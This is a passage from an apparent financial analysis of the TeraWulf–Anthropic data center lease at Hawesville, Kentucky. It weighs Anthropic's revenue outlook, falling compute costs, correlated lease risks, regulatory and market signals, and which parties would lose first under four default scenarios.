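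Recent forecasts have underestimated AI companies' revenue. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for very fast progress, projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

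Revenue is also the one forecast that Todd thinks may have been too optimistic. His median prediction was that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion of revenue by the end of 2026. He found that AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic as well, and that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months. A year's delay would matter far more to Anthropic, which will owe about $117 billion for computing in an average year from late 2027 to 2030, than to someone forecasting technology. Also, 18 months of results are weak evidence about the five years of the Kentucky bonds, let alone the 20 years of the lease.

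Growth had already slowed in the third quarter. Kahn reported that Anthropic wrote in its prospectus, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time." *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) cites a warning in the November filing that growth may slow sharply.

Growth can slow a lot without causing a default. The table below gives a rough estimate of how much. It starts with the roughly $228 billion of cash and available credit that Anthropic had after its November share sale, adds revenue, and subtracts the commitments Anthropic had disclosed by November 10 and its other operating costs. It assumes these operating costs stay at their third-quarter level of about $22.5 billion a year, excluding the charge for matching donations.

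| Revenue after October 2026 | Money left at the end of 2030 | When the money runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 15% a year | $151 billion | Not before 2031 |
| Stays at $81 billion a year | $25 billion | Not before 2031 |
| Falls at once to $61 billion a year | None | Early 2030 |
| Falls at once to $40.5 billion a year | None | Mid-2029 |

If revenue stopped growing entirely, Anthropic could barely cover its costs through 2030. Its existing commitments then fall to about $30 billion a year, which $81 billion of revenue would easily cover. If revenue fell by half, Anthropic would run out of money about a year after the last Hawesville hall opens.

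The table is too favorable to Anthropic in one important respect, because it leaves out contracts the company hasn't signed yet. If Anthropic still has to order some of the servers for its new buildings, $25 billion would buy enough to fill only two and a half campuses the size of Hawesville. Lenders might also withdraw the credit line when Anthropic needed it most. On the other hand, the table leaves out any savings Anthropic might make as its revenue falls.

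Anthropic would therefore default only if its revenue stopped growing, or nearly stopped, for several years. That is possible because its customers can leave at short notice, but it would be much more severe than an ordinary slowdown.

### Would cheaper computing leave the halls empty?

Customers could use more AI every year and still need fewer data centers if each task took much less computing. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games had fallen about 13-fold a year. Answering a question on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

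If the electricity needed for each task also fell 13-fold a year while use grew tenfold a year, Anthropic would need only 77% of its original capacity after one year and 46% after three, but would still owe rent on all of the original capacity.

That example overstates the danger, because the 13-fold drop in price applies to a fixed level of performance. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) cautions that the figure is not an average price. Most of Anthropic's customers move to better models and give them longer and harder tasks, rather than buying the same performance for less. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It would have fallen by more than 90% if customers had bought only the same work at a thirteenth of the price.

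Other measures of use and capacity are also rising, though more slowly than the cost is falling. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites data showing that near-daily AI use has more than doubled. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year. Purchases of computing are weaker evidence of demand than revenue is, because companies buy partly in expectation of future customers. But even with its spending growing that fast, Anthropic was still short of computing in the autumn of 2026.

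Cheaper computing can help a landlord, because each megawatt at Hawesville could support more computing and earn the tenant more. It would hurt the landlord only if the amount of computing per megawatt grew faster than demand for computing.

Losses become more likely if AI models stop improving. Customers would have less reason to pay for the newest model, and competitors could offer the same performance for less each year. Anthropic has so far avoided the full effect of the falling price of a given level of performance by releasing better models, but it could no longer do so. Total demand for computing might hold up because people would still find new uses for cheap AI, but more of the money might go to companies that run inexpensive models. In that case, the data halls at Hawesville would still be useful, but Anthropic might not need them.

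### What Anthropic could cut before the rent

Anthropic can't skip the rent without defaulting, but it has larger bills that it can reduce without breaking a contract. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, a yearly rate of $20 billion, which is about 21 times the average Hawesville rent. The SpaceX contract, which Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice, costs $15 billion a year, though the $20 billion may include some or all of that.

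Anthropic could also spend less on developing new models. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on research computing. The larger figure may include the smaller one, but either way at least three-quarters of the computing bill went to something other than serving customers.

Cutting research would save less than those figures suggest. Where Anthropic has agreed to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, stopping a research project would not lower the bill. Anthropic also needs new models to stay ahead of cheaper competitors, so cutting research could lose it customers and the revenue it needs to pay its rent.

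Anthropic will probably have less room to cut its computing spending by the time the halls open. It plans to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites come into use, Nolan reported. This will save money in good years, but Anthropic will have fewer contracts it can drop if business is bad. Its spending commitment to Google's cloud also rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion between October 26 and November 2, according to Rijo. The increase equals about seven years of average rent at Hawesville.

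Taken alone, the Hawesville rent is one of the last bills Anthropic would stop paying, because it is small and keeps about $10 billion of servers running. But $20 billion of savings is only about a sixth of what Anthropic owes for computing in an average year from late 2027 to 2030. If its revenue collapsed, those savings would not keep it solvent, and the Hawesville lease would become part of a bankruptcy that had little to do with the merits of the site.

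### Would many leases fail together?

If Anthropic fails, TeraWulf's chances of finding a new tenant would depend on whether other AI companies are still expanding at that time. Several landlords have signed similar leases, and some of them depend on the same few companies.

| Campus | Tenant | First term | Contracted revenue | Extra revenue if the tenant extends | Google's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
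| Hawesville, Kentucky | Anthropic | 20 years | About $19 billion | About $14 billion | Maximum not reported |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | 10 years | $6.7 billion | About $9.3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack | 25 years | $9.5 billion | Not reported | $1.3 billion |
| Beacon Point, Texas | Unnamed company | 15 years | At least $9.8 billion | About $15.3 billion | None reported |

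Hut 8, the landlord at Beacon Point, described its tenant only as a "high-investment-grade company", according to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). The tenant therefore has the kind of rating that TeraWulf's lenders hope Anthropic will earn. The rent looks similar in structure to Hawesville's. If it rises at a constant rate through all three five-year extensions, an increase of about 3% a year fits Hut 8's totals, close to the 2.7% estimated for Hawesville.

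The two Fluidstack leases are riskier. Fluidstack can pay its landlords only if its own customers pay it, and Anthropic is one of them. So if Anthropic failed, buildings it never leased could lose their tenant. At Abernathy, investors led by Fluidstack now own the half of the project that TeraWulf sold, so if Fluidstack failed, the campus could lose both its tenant and the backing of one of its owners.

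Google's support protects lenders against some of this. Paul, Weiss puts the amount at Abernathy at $1.3 billion, which equals the notes sold to build the campus. The support at Lake Mariner also equals the notes sold to build that campus. With as much as $44 billion of lease guarantees by July 2026, Google could face claims at many sites in the same year, and the owners of those sites would still need tenants.

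In a market with too many empty halls, the landlord with the least debt can charge the lowest rent. With $5.25 billion of debt, TeraWulf would need at least 70% of Anthropic's average rent from a new tenant. If a similar campus nearby went bankrupt and another company bought it for $3 billion, financed on the same terms, the new owner could cover its costs with 46% of Anthropic's rent. TeraWulf would have to match that rent or leave its halls empty. Each bankruptcy could therefore push down rents for the remaining landlords.

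Large technology companies could add to the surplus. Constellation Research expected Meta to start selling cloud computing and named TeraWulf among the companies this could hurt most. The harm would be indirect, because TeraWulf rents out buildings, not computers. Meta would compete with Fluidstack for customers, and if demand were weak, Meta might sell spare capacity at a price Fluidstack couldn't match.

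The leases won't necessarily fail together, since if Anthropic lost customers to competitors, those competitors might want its data halls. The leases would be most likely to fail together if businesses decided that AI wasn't worth what they were paying for it. The 2026 revenue figures show no sign of that, but it could still happen during a lease that runs to 2048.

### What officials and rating agencies have warned about

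Official warnings about AI have increasingly focused on debt. In October 2025 the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, told Reuters that the AI boom could end in a bust but probably wouldn't cause a financial crisis. His main reason was that companies weren't funding the boom with debt, so shareholders would take most of the losses.

That reassurance doesn't apply well to the Kentucky project, because debt will pay for about five-sixths of it. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. The bank warned that if AI share prices fell sharply, losses could spread to credit markets through the growing links between AI companies and lenders.

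In September 2025, Moody's pointed to the risks in about $300 billion of AI contracts that the software and cloud company Oracle had signed. It was concerned that Oracle would have to build and borrow heavily on the promises of a few AI companies. TeraWulf is in a similar position in Kentucky, with a single tenant and far less other business than Oracle to fall back on.

The IMF and the Bank of England were concerned with the whole financial system, and one $5.25 billion bond sale is a very small part of it. If outside investors provided half of the $5 trillion, the Kentucky bonds would be about 0.2% of that half. The warnings matter to TeraWulf's bondholders because hundreds of similar debts will need new lenders at around the same time. A problem at one large AI company could make investors wary of all these debts, including those of data center owners whose tenants were still paying.

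Investors were already demanding higher interest rates in 2026. Meta, which is far larger and safer than TeraWulf, sold $12.55 billion of bonds for a data center in west Texas at 7.5%. That was half a percentage point more than the rate for a similar project in Louisiana.

### What the November sell-off shows

AI shares fell sharply in November 2026, which could be read as a sign that investors expected demand to weaken. On November 5, shares of the data center developers Cipher Digital, IREN and Applied Digital each fell more than 14%, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). CoreWeave fell 12%. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 lost 4.4%.

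The timing suggests that politics was the main cause of the fall, since midterm voters had backed limits on data centers two days earlier. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall directly to those votes, and Reuters reported that investors feared the Democrats' victory would slow construction. Investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, so the fall is some evidence of doubts about demand, but it doesn't separate those doubts from their other concerns.

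Limits on new data center construction could help a campus that is already under construction. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data center capacity due to open in the United States in 2028, when most of Hawesville should open. If developers had planned exactly as much new capacity as tenants wanted and then lost 30% of it, demand could also fall 30% below those plans without leaving any new space empty. TeraWulf would lose from such limits only if they reached its own site or stopped it from building elsewhere.

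More worryingly, the price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default for five years reached a record high on the same day. CoreWeave's debt is riskier than TeraWulf's in one respect, because it depends on chips rather than buildings. But both companies borrow from investors willing to take risks on AI, who can lose interest in both at once.

Investors also seemed to distinguish between AI companies and their suppliers. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) described a worldwide fall in AI stocks on November 20, the day after Anthropic's record share sale. *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that shares of AI infrastructure companies fell again five days later, while Anthropic's rose. This is consistent with the view that the tenants may do well while some of their landlords struggle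 to borrow, but one day's trading is weak evidence, particularly for a share that had been on the market for less than a week.

### Who loses first in four cases

In the mildest case, AI grows more slowly and Anthropic stays solvent. Anthropic's shareholders would bear most of the cost, because the company would be paying for halls it didn't need. If half the campus stood idle, Anthropic would waste an average of about $475 million a year in rent. TeraWulf would still collect its rent, but Anthropic would be less likely to extend the lease.

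Anthropic could instead fail before TeraWulf finishes the campus. A slowdown alone is unlikely to cause this, since Anthropic should have enough money to last until mid-2029 even if its revenue halved at once. A failure that early would take something more sudden. The losses would be severe because Google's support wouldn't yet cover every building. TeraWulf and Century would lose their investment first, and the bondholders would be left with an unfinished campus and whatever cash TeraWulf hadn't spent.

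If Anthropic failed after the halls opened, the result for bondholders would depend on whether Google's support was still in force. If Anthropic's revenue fell in 2027 or 2028, the company probably wouldn't earn the credit rating that ends the support, so Google would still have to pay when Anthropic ran out of money in 2029 or 2030. If Anthropic prospered until 2029, earned the rating and declined later, the support would have ended. An early slowdown could therefore be safer for bondholders than a late one.

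In the fourth case, Anthropic keeps paying, but TeraWulf can't refinance the roughly $4.8 billion of bonds due at the end of 2031. If the bondholders extended the debt and took all the rent left after operating costs, they would be repaid by early 2041 if the interest rate stayed at 7.75%, or by mid-2042 if it rose to 10%. The lease would then have about six years left. TeraWulf's shareholders would receive nothing from Hawesville for nine or ten years, and the bondholders would depend on Anthropic for much longer than they had planned.

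This last case seems the most likely way for a slowdown to cause losses at Hawesville, because it only requires investors to become afraid at the wrong time. In the two cases of tenant failure, one of the fastest-growing companies in history would have to run out of money.

| Case | First to lose on the campus | Next to lose | What Google owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI grows more slowly, but Anthropic stays solvent | Anthropic's shareholders, through rent on unused halls | TeraWulf's shareholders, if Anthropic doesn't extend the lease | Nothing |
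| Anthropic fails before the campus is complete | TeraWulf and Century | The Kentucky bondholders, and TeraWulf's other creditors if it has guaranteed completion | Nothing for any building with an unopened hall |
| Anthropic fails after the campus is complete | Google while its support lasts, along with TeraWulf and Century if Google ends the lease; afterwards TeraWulf and Century alone | The Kentucky bondholders, if Google's payment and the campus don't cover the debt | Rent or a termination payment, but only while its support lasts |
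| Debt markets are closed when the bonds fall due | TeraWulf and Century | The Kentucky bondholders, if Anthropic stops paying before the rent has repaid them | Nothing |
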